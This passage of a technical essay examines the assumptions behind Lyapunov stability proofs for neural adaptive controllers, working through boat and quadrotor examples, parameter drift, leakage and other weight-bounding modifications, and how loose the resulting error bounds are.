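# The assumptions behind Lyapunov stability guarantees for neural adaptive controllers

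## How a neural adaptive controller works and how its stability is proved

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering for machines whose behaviour the designer only partly knows. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while the machine runs, in response to measured errors, whereas an ordinary controller's settings are fixed. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early work to aircraft autopilots in the 1950s. Fixed settings could have confined a fast aircraft to a small part of its range of speeds and altitudes, because conditions vary so much across that range.

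In a neural adaptive controller, the adjustable settings are the weights of a neural network. During operation, the network learns the part of the machine's behaviour that the designer could not model. Engineers have worked on these controllers since the late 1980s, for machines such as aircraft, drones, satellites and robot arms.

A controller that changes its own parameters in use is hard to certify because nobody can test in advance every controller it might become. Papers on the subject therefore usually include a mathematical proof that the errors stay bounded. Nearly all of these proofs use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, and nearly all have the same basic structure, which can be shown using a machine with one state variable.

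### A loop with one unknown term

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. Take a small boat that runs in a straight line, with $x$ for its speed and $u$ for the thrust of its motor divided by its mass:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + u$$

The dot means "rate of change". The function $f(x)$, which the designer does not know, represents everything except thrust that changes the speed, mostly drag. A helmsman or navigation computer supplies a reference signal $x_d(t)$, the speed wanted at each moment. The tracking error is $e = x - x_d$. Feedback means measuring $x$, calculating $e$ and setting the thrust to counteract it.

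Feedback alone reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Suppose the controller applies $u = \dot{x}_d - ke$, with $k$ a positive constant. The error then obeys $\dot{e} = f(x) - ke$. If drag holds $f$ near −0.6 metres per second squared and $k$ is 1 per second, the boat settles about 0.6 metres per second below the desired speed. Raising $k$ to 10 cuts the shortfall to 0.06. But a large $k$ also amplifies noise from the speed sensor and may require more thrust than the motor can produce. A designer who knew $f$ could subtract it, applying $u = \dot{x}_d - f(x) - ke$. The error would then obey $\dot{e} = -ke$ and decay exponentially to zero.

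The designer therefore needs an approximation of $f$. Towing the boat in a tank beforehand would provide one, but that approximation would become inaccurate once weed grew on the hull or the boat took on cargo. Learning during operation covers conditions that no one measured in advance. Annaswamy and Fradkov list ageing, drift and other changes in the plant as the usual reasons for wanting a controller that retunes itself. In aviation, the reason has often been damage. According to Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, the first neural flight controllers were meant to handle unexpected faults and unusual flying conditions.

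The network in the simplest designs is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{f}(x) = \hat{W}^T\mu(x) = \hat{w}_1\mu_1(x) + \dots + \hat{w}_N\mu_N(x).$$

Each $\mu_i$ is a fixed function, often a Gaussian bump centred on one speed, and the weight $\hat{w}_i$ sets its height. The vector $\mu(x)$ of all the bump values is called the regressor. The controller adjusts only the weights during operation, and the designer fixes the centres and widths beforehand. Much of what follows depends on this restriction. Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that even designs with many-layered networks have mostly adjusted only the outer layer, because proofs become very hard when the hidden layers are adjusted too.

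With the network in place of $f$, the controller applies

$$u = \dot{x}_d - \hat{W}^T\mu(x) - ke.$$

The last part is the update law, the rule for changing the weights. At the start the weights are wrong, so the controller adds a wrong correction to the thrust. This changes the boat's speed, which the network then learns from. Even if the plant is linear, adjusting the weights while using them to control the boat makes the whole loop nonlinear, so the standard tests for linear systems can't determine whether it is stable.

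### Energy that can only fall

Lyapunov's method avoids solving the equations of motion. A damped pendulum shows how. For a mass $m$ on a rod of length $l$, with friction coefficient $b$ and angle $\varphi$ from the vertical, the equation of motion in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* becomes, with no motor at the pivot,

$$ml^2\ddot{\varphi} + b\dot{\varphi} + mgl\sin\varphi = 0.$$

The pendulum's total energy is the sum of its kinetic and potential energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}ml^2\dot{\varphi}^2 + mgl(1-\cos\varphi)$. Differentiating $E$ and substituting the equation of motion gives $\dot{E} = -b\dot{\varphi}^2$, so friction can only remove energy. A pendulum that starts with too little energy to reach the top will therefore never reach it. We can conclude this without solving for $\varphi(t)$.

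A Lyapunov function is any quantity that, like $E$, is zero at the desired condition, positive everywhere else, and never increases along any motion of the system. It need not be a physical energy, and finding one takes skill.

The pendulum argument has a gap that also appears in adaptive control. At the end of each swing $\dot{\varphi}$ is zero, so $\dot{E}$ is momentarily zero too, even though the pendulum is away from its resting place. A derivative that is never positive but can be zero away from the goal is called negative semi-definite. With such a derivative, Lyapunov's theorem shows only that the motion stays bounded. To prove that the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom, we must also show that it cannot remain at an angle where the energy has stopped falling. It cannot, because gravity pulls it back down.

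### The ideal proof

Assume for now that the network can match $f$ perfectly. Some fixed but unknown vector $W^*$, the ideal weights, then gives $f(x) = W^{*T}\mu(x)$ at every $x$. Write $\tilde{W} = \hat{W} - W^*$ for the weight error. Putting the controller into the plant equation gives

$$\dot{e} = f(x) + u - \dot{x}_d = -\tilde{W}^T\mu(x) - ke.$$

Without the first term, the error would decay by itself. That term is the network's current mistake, which the designer cannot compute because $W^*$ is unknown.

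Now choose as a Lyapunov function the squared tracking error plus the squared weight error, with a positive constant $\gamma$ to set the balance between them:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\tilde{W}^T\tilde{W}.$$

Nobody can evaluate $V$ while the boat is running, since it contains $\tilde{W}$. It exists only on paper, and the proof asks no more of it than that. Because $W^*$ is constant, the weight error changes at the same rate as the weights themselves, and differentiating gives

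$$\dot{V} = e\dot{e} + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\tilde{W}^T\dot{\hat{W}} = -ke^2 + \tilde{W}^T\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\dot{\hat{W}} - \mu(x)e\right).$$

The unknown $\tilde{W}$ now multiplies a bracket in which everything is either measurable or the designer's to choose. Setting the bracket to zero fixes the update law:

$$\dot{\hat{W}} = \gamma\,\mu(x)\,e, \qquad\text{which leaves}\qquad \dot{V} = -ke^2.$$

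The law also makes intuitive sense. If the boat runs faster than commanded, $e$ is positive, so the network has been underestimating $f$ at the present speed. The law raises the weights of the bumps active at that speed, in proportion to how active they are. Emami and colleagues derive the same law for a plant with several states, with a matrix of learning rates in place of $\gamma$. The cancellation depends on the network's output being linear in its weights. If the weights were inside the bumps, the network's mistake would no longer be a product of $\tilde{W}$ and a known signal, and no update law could cancel the bracketed term in the same way.

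Since $V$ never rises, $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ can never exceed the starting value $V(0)$, and the weight error is bounded in a similar way, so everything stays bounded. The proof must still show that $e$ goes to zero. It has the same gap as the pendulum proof, because $\dot{V}$ is zero whenever $e = 0$, whatever the weights are. The argument that closed this gap for the pendulum does not directly apply here, because a reference signal that changes with time makes the loop depend on time.

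The usual proof has two steps. First, $V$ falls and cannot go below zero, so it tends to a limit. Its total decrease is the integral of $ke^2$ over all time, so that integral is finite. This alone does not prove that $e$ tends to zero. For example, a signal with spikes of height one at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and widths of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, has a finite integral but does not tend to zero.

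The second step uses Barbalat's lemma to rule out the spikes. As stated in *Convergence of incremental adaptive systems* (2013), the lemma is that a uniformly continuous function whose integral has a finite limit converges to zero. Roughly, a uniformly continuous function cannot jump by a given amount in an arbitrarily short time, as ever-thinner spikes would have to. A bounded rate of change guarantees uniform continuity. In the boat's loop, $e$ and $\tilde{W}$ are bounded, and $x = e + x_d$ is bounded if the reference signal is. The regressor $\mu(x)$ is then bounded, and so is $\dot{e}$. Hence $e^2$ has a bounded rate of change, so the lemma applies and $e$ goes to zero. This boundedness can be hard to establish in more complicated designs, so *A note on establishing convergence in adaptive systems* (2018) suggests a way to avoid using the lemma.

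### Good tracking with wrong weights

The proof does not show that the weights approach $W^*$. A one-weight case that can be solved exactly shows how far from $W^*$ they can end up.

Take a plant that runs away if left alone, $\dot{x} = 3x + u$, and a controller that has to hold it at zero. The "network" is the single term $\hat{w}x$, the ideal weight is 3, and the learning starts from $\hat{w} = 0$, with $k = \gamma = 1$ and $x = 1$. Since the reference is zero, $e = x$, and the loop becomes

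$$\dot{e} = -(1+\tilde{w})e, \qquad \dot{\tilde{w}} = e^2.$$

Differentiating $e^2 + (1+\tilde{w})^2$ shows that it stays constant along every solution. At the start it equals $1 + 4 = 5$. At the end $e$ is zero, so $\tilde{w} = \sqrt{5} - 1 \approx 1.24$, and the weight settles at about 4.24. Starting from $x = 2$ instead would give a final weight of about 4.83. Both weights bring the error to zero, but the true value is 3, and the final weight depends on the starting point.

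In the same solution, the tracking error grows from 1 to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, before falling toward zero, because the controller starts with no information about the unstable plant. Meanwhile $V$ falls steadily, from 5 at the start to 3 when the error peaks. A decreasing Lyapunov function therefore doesn't rule out large transients, since the tracking error can more than double as long as the weight error shrinks enough to offset the increase.

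With many weights, zero tracking error constrains the weights even less. If the boat cruises at a constant five metres per second, zero error requires only that the network give the right drag at that speed. That is one equation for $N$ unknown weights, and the network's drag estimate at two metres per second may be useless. To force every weight to its ideal value, the reference signal must keep changing the plant's state, a condition called persistence of excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard it as a strength that tracking does not depend on learning, because the controlled system behaves acceptably before the learning is complete, and even if it never is. That is fair as long as the ideal assumptions hold, but this independence also makes a small tracking error poor evidence that the network has a correct model of the plant.

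### From the MIT rule to Lyapunov design

Early designers obtained their update laws in a more direct way. Whitaker and colleagues proposed in 1958 what became the MIT rule, which moves an adjustable setting $\theta$ downhill on the squared error:

$$\dot{\theta} = -\gamma\, e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

This is gradient descent, the principle behind most neural network training today. It came with no stability proof. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, calls the years of early adaptive flight control the "brave era" and describes its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!"

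The MIT rule can make a loop unstable, above all, as Annaswamy and Fradkov explain, when there is enough lag between the measurement of the error and the adjustment of the settings. A small calculation shows the mechanism. Let the plant be $\ddot{y} + a_1\dot{y} + a_2y = \kappa\theta r$, where $r$ is the command, $\kappa$ is an unknown positive gain and the controller adjusts only $\theta$. The desired response $y_m$ obeys the same equation with $r$ alone on the right. The MIT rule becomes $\dot{\theta} = -\gamma e y_m$, once $\gamma$ has absorbed the constant $\kappa$. For a constant command, with $y_m$ settled at $r/a_2$, the error $e = y - y_m$ then obeys

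$$\dddot{e} + a_1\ddot{e} + a_2\dot{e} + \frac{\gamma\kappa r^2}{a_2}\,e = 0,$$

and its solutions die out only if $\gamma\kappa r^2 < a_1a_2^2$. The command enters squared. Doubling it does to stability what quadrupling the learning rate would do, so an autopilot that behaved well on gentle commands could break into growing oscillations on a large one.

During the 1960s Grayson, Shackcloth and Butchart, Parks, and Monopoli reversed the procedure by starting with a Lyapunov function and deriving the update law from it, as in the boat's loop. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule uses only part of a Lyapunov function, the squared error, without the term for the errors in the settings. The two kinds of law can look similar, as Åström's derivation of both for the plant $\dot{y} = -ay + bu$ shows. The MIT rule multiplies the error by filtered copies of the command and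 the output, while the Lyapunov law uses the unfiltered signals. The Lyapunov law gives $\dot{V} = -a_me^2$ at every learning rate and for every size of command, where $a_m$ is the decay rate that the designer asked for.

### What the proof uses or hides

The proof for the boat is short, and it leans on six assumptions.

- The network with its ideal weights reproduces $f$ exactly at every $x$ that the plant visits; if a bounded reconstruction error remains, the proof shows only that the tracking error ends up in a band around zero.
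- The designer knows the input gain, that is, how strongly and in which direction $u$ moves the plant, which the equation $\dot{x} = f(x) + u$ quietly sets to one.
- Sensors measure every state of the plant at every instant, without noise or delay.
- The plant has no unmodelled dynamics, so the motor delivers the thrust at the moment the controller asks for it, and nothing bends or lags in between.
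- The ideal weights are constant, which means that $f$ does not change while the network is learning it.
- The weights change continuously, whereas a digital computer changes them in steps.

The designer needs to know the sign of the input gain $b$ but not its size. In Åström's example, the Lyapunov function $V$ divides the squared errors in the settings by $b$, which makes $b$ drop out of the update law. But $V$ stays positive only if $b$ is positive.

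The argument also doesn't strictly require the ideal weights to be constant. Emami and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable even for a changing plant, provided that the ideal weights move much more slowly than the adjustable ones. But they concede that in many applications the designer cannot measure all the states, and some disturbances depend on time as well as on the state. Without full measurement, the designer has to know other things about the plant. For the linear plants that Annaswamy and Fradkov review, the standard designs require knowing the number of states, the difference between the numbers of poles and zeros in the plant's transfer function, and that the zeros are stable, so that no internal motion can grow without showing in the output.

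Updating the weights in discrete steps adds a term that works against the decrease of $V$. When a weight moves by a finite amount, its squared error changes by the term that the proof cancels plus the square of the step, which is always positive. In continuous time the squared term is negligible, so any positive $\gamma$ works. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a discrete-time law, due to Goodwin and colleagues, that divides each step by a constant plus the squared length of the regressor. The learning rate that multiplies this normalized step must lie between 0 and 2.

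The ideal proof allows any $\gamma$, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, because a designer could then raise the learning rate without limit. In practice the learning rate is limited by parts of the machine that $\dot{x} = f(x) + u$ leaves out. Emami and colleagues warn that aggressive learning can saturate the actuators and excite unmodelled dynamics, and they report that designers typically find $k$ and the learning rates by trial and error. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider robustness to unmodelled dynamics considerably harder to secure than robustness to bounded disturbances or to slowly changing parameters.

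All six concern the plant and its hardware, whereas an error in the derivation is a different kind of fault. If someone writes the update law with a minus sign, for example, the two terms in the bracket add up instead of cancelling, $\dot{V}$ becomes $-ke^2 - 2e\tilde{W}^T\mu(x)$, and the claim that it is never positive is false. A paper might also conclude from $\dot{V} \le 0$ that the weights converge to their ideal values, but the plant whose weight settled at 4.24 is a counterexample. A careful reader or a proof-checking program can find such errors without access to the boat. Until someone corrects them, the theorem remains unproved, even for a plant that meets every assumption.

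Suppose instead that the algebra is correct but the boat's propeller takes half a second to spin up. Each line of the proof is still true of the equation $\dot{x} = f(x) + u$, but the boat's motion follows a different equation. Checking the proof can't reveal this mismatch, because the proof leaves out the propeller's dynamics; somebody has to time the motor. The mismatch doesn't show that the boat will be unstable, since Lyapunov's conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, and a controller often tolerates a short lag quite well. But the owner's confidence in the boat then has to come from trials on the water, or from a different theorem that accounts for the propeller.

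## A quadrotor controller in a 2026 textbook, and what "ultimately bounded" promises

A real network never fits the unknown function exactly, so the ideal proof fails. The mismatch that remains after the best possible fit is the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ in the equations, most proofs for neural controllers reach a weaker result, that the errors are uniformly ultimately bounded. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a trajectory is ultimately bounded if it stays within a given bound from some finite time onward. That time may depend on the size of the initial error, but "uniformly" means that it does not depend on the starting time. The errors need not go to zero. Emami and colleagues remark that most of the neural schemes they survey guarantee only this result, and an early example in their textbook shows how it is usually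 proved.

### A drone with fifteen neurons

The example is a simulated quadrotor with a mass of 0.58 kilograms. The controller steers its altitude and its roll, pitch and yaw angles using equations that hold near hover. A network of 15 Gaussian functions, whose centres and widths the designer draws at random, has to learn the rest in flight, including wind, the extra lift near the ground and the rotors' imperfections. The simulated rotors lag behind their commands with a time constant of 0.01 seconds. They also have a dead zone, so a command below 1 produces no thrust and a larger one produces less thrust than commanded. If that 1 is a newton and each rotor loses exactly that much, the quadrotor loses about 6.9 metres per second squared of upward acceleration, roughly two-thirds of gravity.

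Thrust sets acceleration, not velocity, so the controller works with a filtered error $s = \dot{e} + \lambda e$, where $\lambda$ is 10. If $s$ stays within some bound, $e$ ends within a tenth of it. Otherwise the design is the boat's, with $s$ in place of $e$, a gain $k$ of 20 and a learning rate $\gamma$ of 30. (The network's inputs include the thrusts that its own output helps to set, which calls for a condition on the input gain.) Along one axis, the calculation that gave $\dot{V} = -ke^2$ for the boat now leaves

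$$\dot{V} = -ks^2 + s\varepsilon = -s(ks - \varepsilon).$$

This is negative whenever $k|s| > |\varepsilon|$. The textbook stops there, "guaranteeing bounded tracking error". It assumes that $\varepsilon$ has a bound, which depends on where the drone flies, and gives no value for it. If the bound is 1, a reader would naturally conclude that $s$ ends up within $\varepsilon/k$, or 0.05.

### How V can grow while the error is small

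That conclusion does not follow. $V$ also contains the weight error, and the inequality shows only that $V$ falls outside the strip $|s| < 0.05$. Inside the strip $V$ may rise, and since $s$ is small there, a sustained rise has to come from the weight error. A proof of boundedness needs the region where $V$ may rise to fit inside a level set of $V$, which is an ellipse around the origin in the plane of $s$ and $\tilde{W}$. The strip is unbounded in the $\tilde{W}$ direction, so no ellipse contains it.

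The inequality does limit how fast $V$ can grow. The expression $s\varepsilon - ks^2$ is largest at $s = \varepsilon/2k$, where it equals $\varepsilon^2/4k$, or 0.0125 per second with these numbers. Starting from zero, $V$ could reach 45 after an hour, which allows an $s$ of about 9.5. This limit on $s$ grows with the square root of time, so it gives no fixed bound.

The weights really can grow in this way. Take the boat again with $k = 20$ and $\gamma = 30$, and give it a network with a single basis function, $x$ itself, so that the network can draw only straight lines through the origin. Let the unknown function be very nearly a square root,

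$$f(x) = \tfrac{7}{6}\sqrt{x} - \tfrac{1}{480}x^{5/2}.$$

Between speeds of 0 and 1, any fixed weight leaves a bounded reconstruction error. Now let the reference signal slow the boat so that $x = (1+t)^{-1/2}$. The loop then has the exact solution

$$\hat{w} = (1+t)^{1/4}, \qquad e = \tfrac{1}{120}(1+t)^{-1/4}.$$

Matching a square root closer to zero takes a steeper line, so the weight never stops growing. After 10,000 seconds it has grown from 1 to 10, while the tracking error has shrunk to less than a thousandth. Someone watching only the tracking error would see the controller keep improving.

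This is parameter drift, which Emami and colleagues acknowledge directly after their proof. They add that very large weights turn the controller into a form of high-gain feedback. In their simulation of a small-scale NASA transport aircraft, the weights of a 20-neuron network appeared to settle, but with 70 neurons they drifted. Drift can look harmless until the command changes and the regressor is no longer small. Combined with the oversized weights, the larger regressor can then cause a sudden burst of error.

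The missing step is a fault in the derivation. It is easy to repair, though the repair changes the size of the bound.

### Leakage, and what the bound comes to

$\dot{V}$ needs a term that becomes strongly negative when the weights are large. Ioannou and Kokotovic supplied one by adding leakage, also called sigma-modification, to the update law:

$$\dot{\hat{W}} = \gamma\left(\mu e - \sigma\hat{W}\right).$$

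Here $\sigma$ is a small positive constant, and $e$ stands for the boat's error or for the drone's $s$. The new term pulls every weight back toward zero, and it adds $-\sigma\tilde{W}^T\hat{W}$ to $\dot{V}$. Two standard inequalities then separate the products:

$$-\sigma\tilde{W}^T\hat{W} \le -\tfrac{\sigma}{2}|\tilde{W}|^2 + \tfrac{\sigma}{2}|W^*|^2, \qquad e\varepsilon \le \tfrac{k}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2k}.$$

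Putting both into $\dot{V}$ gives

$$\dot{V} \le -cV + d, \qquad c = \min(k, \sigma\gamma), \qquad d = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2k} + \frac{\sigma|W^*|^2}{2}.$$

Now $V$ falls whenever it exceeds $d/c$, whether the excess comes from the tracking error or the weights, and the excess decays exponentially. Because $V$ includes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, the size of the error eventually stays below any bound larger than $\sqrt{2d/c}$. Later in the same chapter, Emami and colleagues say that such proofs typically establish an inequality of this form. Their quadrotor proof does not, because its update law has no leakage.

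For illustration, we can keep $k = 20$, $\gamma = 30$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and set $\sigma = 0.1$ and the length of the ideal weights, $|W^*|$, to 5. Then $c$ is 3 and $d$ is $0.025 + 1.25 = 1.275$, so the error ends within about 0.92, about 18 times the 0.05 that the unfinished proof suggested. About 98 percent of $d$ comes from $|W^*|$ and the rest from the reconstruction error. Nobody knows $|W^*|$, because calculating it would require the function that the network is meant to learn.

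For the drone, 0.92 is a bound on $s$, so an angle could be off by about 0.092 radians, or 5 degrees. The commanded roll angle in the textbook's test swings by only 0.2 radians to either side.

The bound also does not show that the network learns anything. A controller that starts with no tracking error and all its weights at zero has $V(0) = |W^*|^2/2\gamma \approx 0.417$, which is already below the final level $d/c = 0.425$. The corresponding limit on the weight error is 5.05, slightly more than the initial error of 5.

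With the network switched off, if only one bump is active at a time, so that $|\mu|$ is at most 1, the unknown function is at most $5 + 1$, and feedback alone keeps the error within $6/20 = 0.30$. A more careful argument for the controller with leakage, which puts the limit on the weight error back into the equation for $\dot{e}$, also gives 0.30. If all 15 bumps can be fully active at once, feedback alone guarantees only that the error stays within about 1.02, so the 0.92 is a small improvement. The network may well do far better in practice, but the theorem gives the owner little reason to expect it.

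A designer might hope to tighten the bound by adjusting $\sigma$. As long as $\sigma\gamma$ is below $k$,

$$\frac{2d}{c} = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{k\sigma\gamma} + \frac{|W^*|^2}{\gamma},$$

and the last term doesn't contain $\sigma$. It alone keeps the bound above 0.91. Only a faster learning rate reduces it, and a bound of 0.1 would take a $\gamma$ of about 3,300, over a hundred times the textbook's value. The bound therefore rewards very fast learning, which real hardware limits.

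Leakage also has a cost that is not just an artefact of the proof. Kim, Calise and Hovakimyan, in *Several Extensions in Methods for Adaptive Output Feedback Control*, point out that once the tracking error is small, the leakage term dominates the update law and drives the weights toward zero. The error then fails to vanish even if the network could fit the function perfectly. A boat at constant speed with one active bump shows the size of the effect. Setting both rates of change to zero, with $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

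$$\hat{w} = \frac{w^*}{1 + k\sigma}, \qquad e = \frac{\sigma w^*}{1 + k\sigma}.$$

With $w^* = 5$, the network keeps only a third of the correct weight, and the boat's speed settles 0.17 from the commanded value. Without the network, the error would be 0.25. Cutting $\sigma$ to 0.001 nearly removes the remaining error but makes the guarantee worse.

| | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
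| Proven bound on the error, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and ideal weights of length 5 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| Actual steady error, one active bump and a perfect fit | 0.17 | 0.005 |

A designer who tuned this controller to minimise the proven bound would choose the setting that tracks worse.

Unknown weights also cause trouble in methods other than leakage. *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) derives a bound of $\sqrt{C/\lambda_{\min}(Q)}$ on the tracking error, where $Q$ is a matrix that the designer picks. But $C$ depends on the sizes of the weights and their errors, so the formula gives a bound only if those sizes have been bounded some other way. Where no limit on the weights is known, the paper advises choosing a large number and then adjusting the design parameters. The formula can then be computed, but the guarantee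 depends on the guessed number being large enough.

### Other ways to hold the weights

The simplest alternative stops the learning whenever the error is below $\varepsilon/k$. Engineers call this a dead zone too, though it is part of the update law and unrelated to the rotors. It closes the gap because $V$ falls while the error is above the threshold, and the weights are frozen while it is below, so $V$ has the same value when the error returns to the threshold as when it dropped below it. The designer has to know a bound on $\varepsilon$ to set the threshold.

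Projection keeps the weights inside a chosen ball. *A New Class of Modular Adaptive Controllers, Part II* (Patre, Dupree and colleagues, 2008) gives the rule case by case. The weights follow the ordinary update law inside the ball, and also on its surface if the update points inward or along the surface. If the update points outward, the controller removes the outward component, and the weights slide along the surface. Provided that $W^*$ lies inside the ball, removing that component can only help $V$ to fall. The weights cannot drift out of the ball, and nothing pulls them toward zero while they are inside. But the designer must know a ball that contains $W^*$. With a radius of 5, the weight error could be as large as 10, and the error equation gives a bound of 0.55 in the case of one active bump, compared with 0.30 for feedback alone.

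Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification multiplies the leakage by the size of the error, so that it fades as tracking improves:

$$\dot{\hat{W}} = \gamma\left(\mu e - \sigma|e|\hat{W}\right).$$

In the one-state loop this gives

$$\dot{V} \le -|e|\left(k|e| - |\varepsilon| + \tfrac{\sigma}{2}|\tilde{W}|^2 - \tfrac{\sigma}{2}|W^*|^2\right),$$

so a large enough weight error now makes the bracket positive, just as a large tracking error does, and neither can run away. Kim and colleagues prove boundedness for a more elaborate version, in which the controller sees only the plant's output and also adjusts the hidden layer. The fading has a side effect, though. When $e$ is exactly zero the law does nothing, so weights that are far too large but happen to cause no error can stay as they are indefinitely. They remain bounded, but nothing brings them into a ball of fixed size, as "ultimately bounded"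 would require.

In simulation the differences are modest. Kim and colleagues controlled an oscillator with a five-neuron network and found that the weights fell back toward zero under leakage but settled at non-zero values under e-modification. E-modification took longer to adapt and left a smaller steady error. On the transport aircraft, each safeguard made tracking slightly worse when there was no drift to prevent. With 20 neurons, Emami and colleagues found a mean pitch-rate error of 0.00028 radians per second with the plain update law, 0.00033 with e-modification, 0.00045 with leakage and 0.00046 with the dead zone. With the drifting 70-neuron network, they report that the modifications stopped the drift and that e-modification performed best.

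### A bound without a size

Even after the repair, a designer cannot calculate the bound before the machine runs, because $\varepsilon$ and $W^*$ are unknown. The control theorist Brian Anderson used the example of a small motor to argue that a theorem that the current stays bounded is of little use if the bound allows a huge current.

An ultimate bound also applies only after some initial period. In the textbook's test, the drone starts with a yaw error of 0.1 radians, so with $k = 20$ and $\lambda = 10$ the feedback terms alone command an angular acceleration of $20 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 20$ radians per second squared. Emami and colleagues note that this initial command is high and that rotor lag softens it. The theorem does not include a limit on rotor thrust.

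French, Szepesvari and Rogers (1997), in *Uncertainty, Performance, and Model Dependency in Approximate Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, complained that neuro-control had paid little attention to such matters. They set out to bound a cost function for the whole transient, which adds up the squared state, and optionally the squared control input, over all the time the plant spends outside a small target region. They could bound this cost in advance if the designer knew how large the unknown function might be, on average, over the operating region. They concluded that nobody can bound the transient in advance without that knowledge.

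In the paper's worked example, the plant has one state, the unknown function has a known size and a slope of at most 1, and the controller has to bring the state from 0.5 to within 0.1 of zero. By the paper's calculation, guaranteeing reasonable performance requires polynomials of degree 98 or higher on each side of the target.

Adding neurons reduces $\varepsilon$, but it can also loosen the leakage bound by increasing $|W^*|$. For example, if the unknown function equals 1 everywhere and $N$ basis functions of height 1 cover the range side by side without overlapping, every ideal weight is 1 and $|W^*|$ is $\sqrt{N}$. With a learning rate of 30, the part of the bound that comes from the ideal weights is about 0.7 for 15 neurons and 7 for 1,500, although both networks fit the function perfectly. The learning rate would have to grow in proportion to $N$ to keep this part constant.

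Later work by the same group suggests that this is more than a weakness of the proof. French, Szepesvari and Rogers (2002), in *An asymptotic scaling analysis of LQ performance of an approximate adaptive control*, showed that the performance of a standard design, measured by their cost function, diverges as the designer refines the network. The result covers "mono-resolution" networks, roughly those whose basis functions all share one scale, a class that includes types popular in applications. The 1997 paper had already reported that the performance of Gaussian networks with a fixed learning rate does not, in general, stay bounded as the networks grow. Both papers also describe constructions that avoid the problem, so the problem is a reason to choose the learning rate and the network together. The quadrotor's designer does this by hand, trying different numbers of neurons and learning rates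 in simulation.

Bounds on the input are still uncommon. The University of Southampton's *Nonlinear Adaptive Control* project page describes the group's accounting for control effort as unique in adaptive control theory. That may overstate it, since Xargay, Hovakimyan and Cao present L1 adaptive control, a design that bounds the input and output together, including during the transient. Those bounds tighten as the adaptation rate rises, so faster learning improves the guarantee here too.

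### Designs that drive the error to zero

The simplest Lyapunov design guarantees only ultimate boundedness, but others bring the error to zero despite $\varepsilon$. Sliding-mode control subtracts a term $Q\,\mathrm{sgn}(s)$, which pushes against the error with strength $Q$ however small the error is. In the drone's calculation, $\dot{V}$ becomes $-ks^2 + s\varepsilon - Q|s|$. If $Q$ is at least as large as $|\varepsilon|$, this is never above $-ks^2$, so the proof for the ideal case works again. But the term switches infinitely fast near zero error, which makes real actuators chatter.

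Emami and colleagues tried this on their quadrotor, with an update law that raises $Q$ as long as any error remains. When they replaced the switch with a smooth function, the chattering disappeared and the mean altitude error stayed at about 5 centimetres. However, they prove stability only for the switching version, and an engineer would prefer to fly the smooth one.

RISE feedback, short for "robust integral of the sign of the error", keeps the command continuous. Patre and colleagues apply it to robot arms and similar machines, whose torque is the sum of a network's output and

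$$(k_s+1)\left[e_2(t) - e_2(0)\right] + \int_0^t \left[(k_s+1)\alpha_2 e_2 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{sgn}(e_2)\right]d\tau.$$

Here $e_2$ is a filtered error, and $k_s$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ are gains. The switching function is inside an integral, so a change in its sign changes only the slope of the torque. While $e_2$ is positive, the integral grows at a rate of at least $\beta_1$. It can therefore match any disturbance that changes slowly enough, and the tracking error goes to zero.

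This stronger conclusion requires other assumptions, including more knowledge of quantities that were supposed to be unknown. Known constants must bound the disturbance and its first two time derivatives, as well as the reconstruction error and its derivatives. The ideal weights must lie within a known ball. Friction must vary smoothly with speed, which rules out friction that jumps when a joint reverses. A sudden knock is also ruled out because its rate of change has no bound. The gain $\beta_1$ must exceed a sum of these known constants, and $k_s$ must be larger the farther from the target the arm may start. RISE feedback can bring the error to zero even without a network, which is meant to reduce the feedback effort required.

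Hayakawa (2005), in *A New Characterization on the Approximation of Nonlinear Functions via Neural Networks*, uses neither switching nor leakage. Suppose the controller must hold the plant at an equilibrium, $x = 0$, and the reconstruction error is zero there and satisfies $|\varepsilon(x)| \le \ell|x|$ for some slope $\ell$. Then $\dot{V} \le -(k-\ell)x^2$, and the plain update law is enough if $k$ exceeds $\ell$. A large enough network can meet that condition when the unknown function is continuous and piecewise smooth and vanishes at the equilibrium. In a steady wind, the condition fails because the unknown force is not zero at the drone's intended hover point.

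### Comparing the error with the bound

Neither paper compares the observed error with the bound it proves. Emami and colleagues report mean tracking and estimation errors for the transport aircraft but no value for the bound. Kim and colleagues give the ultimate bound as a formula with more than a dozen constants and plot the simulated errors, but they don't evaluate the formula. The constants are unknown on a real machine, but whoever writes a simulation knows the function $f$ and could fit the ideal weights to it directly, so a simulation study can reasonably be expected to plot the error next to the bound.

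Other branches of control do make the comparison. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) plots its networks' errors across the operating region together with the limits from its two theorems. Those networks are trained beforehand and stay fixed in use, and each imitates a control law whose correct output can be computed at every point.

The textbook's figures do allow a different rough check. In the error equation, $e$ is a smoothed copy of the network's estimation error, divided by $k$. Over a long run, the mean tracking error should therefore be at most about the mean estimation error divided by $k$. For the transport aircraft with the plain update law, that is 0.018 divided by 18, or 0.001 radians per second. The three measured means run from 0.00005 to 0.0003, so the simulation agrees with the equation. But the check uses the estimation error measured during the run, and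 the guarantee was supposed to limit that error in advance.

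## A 1996 robot-arm controller, and the region where the network is assumed to fit

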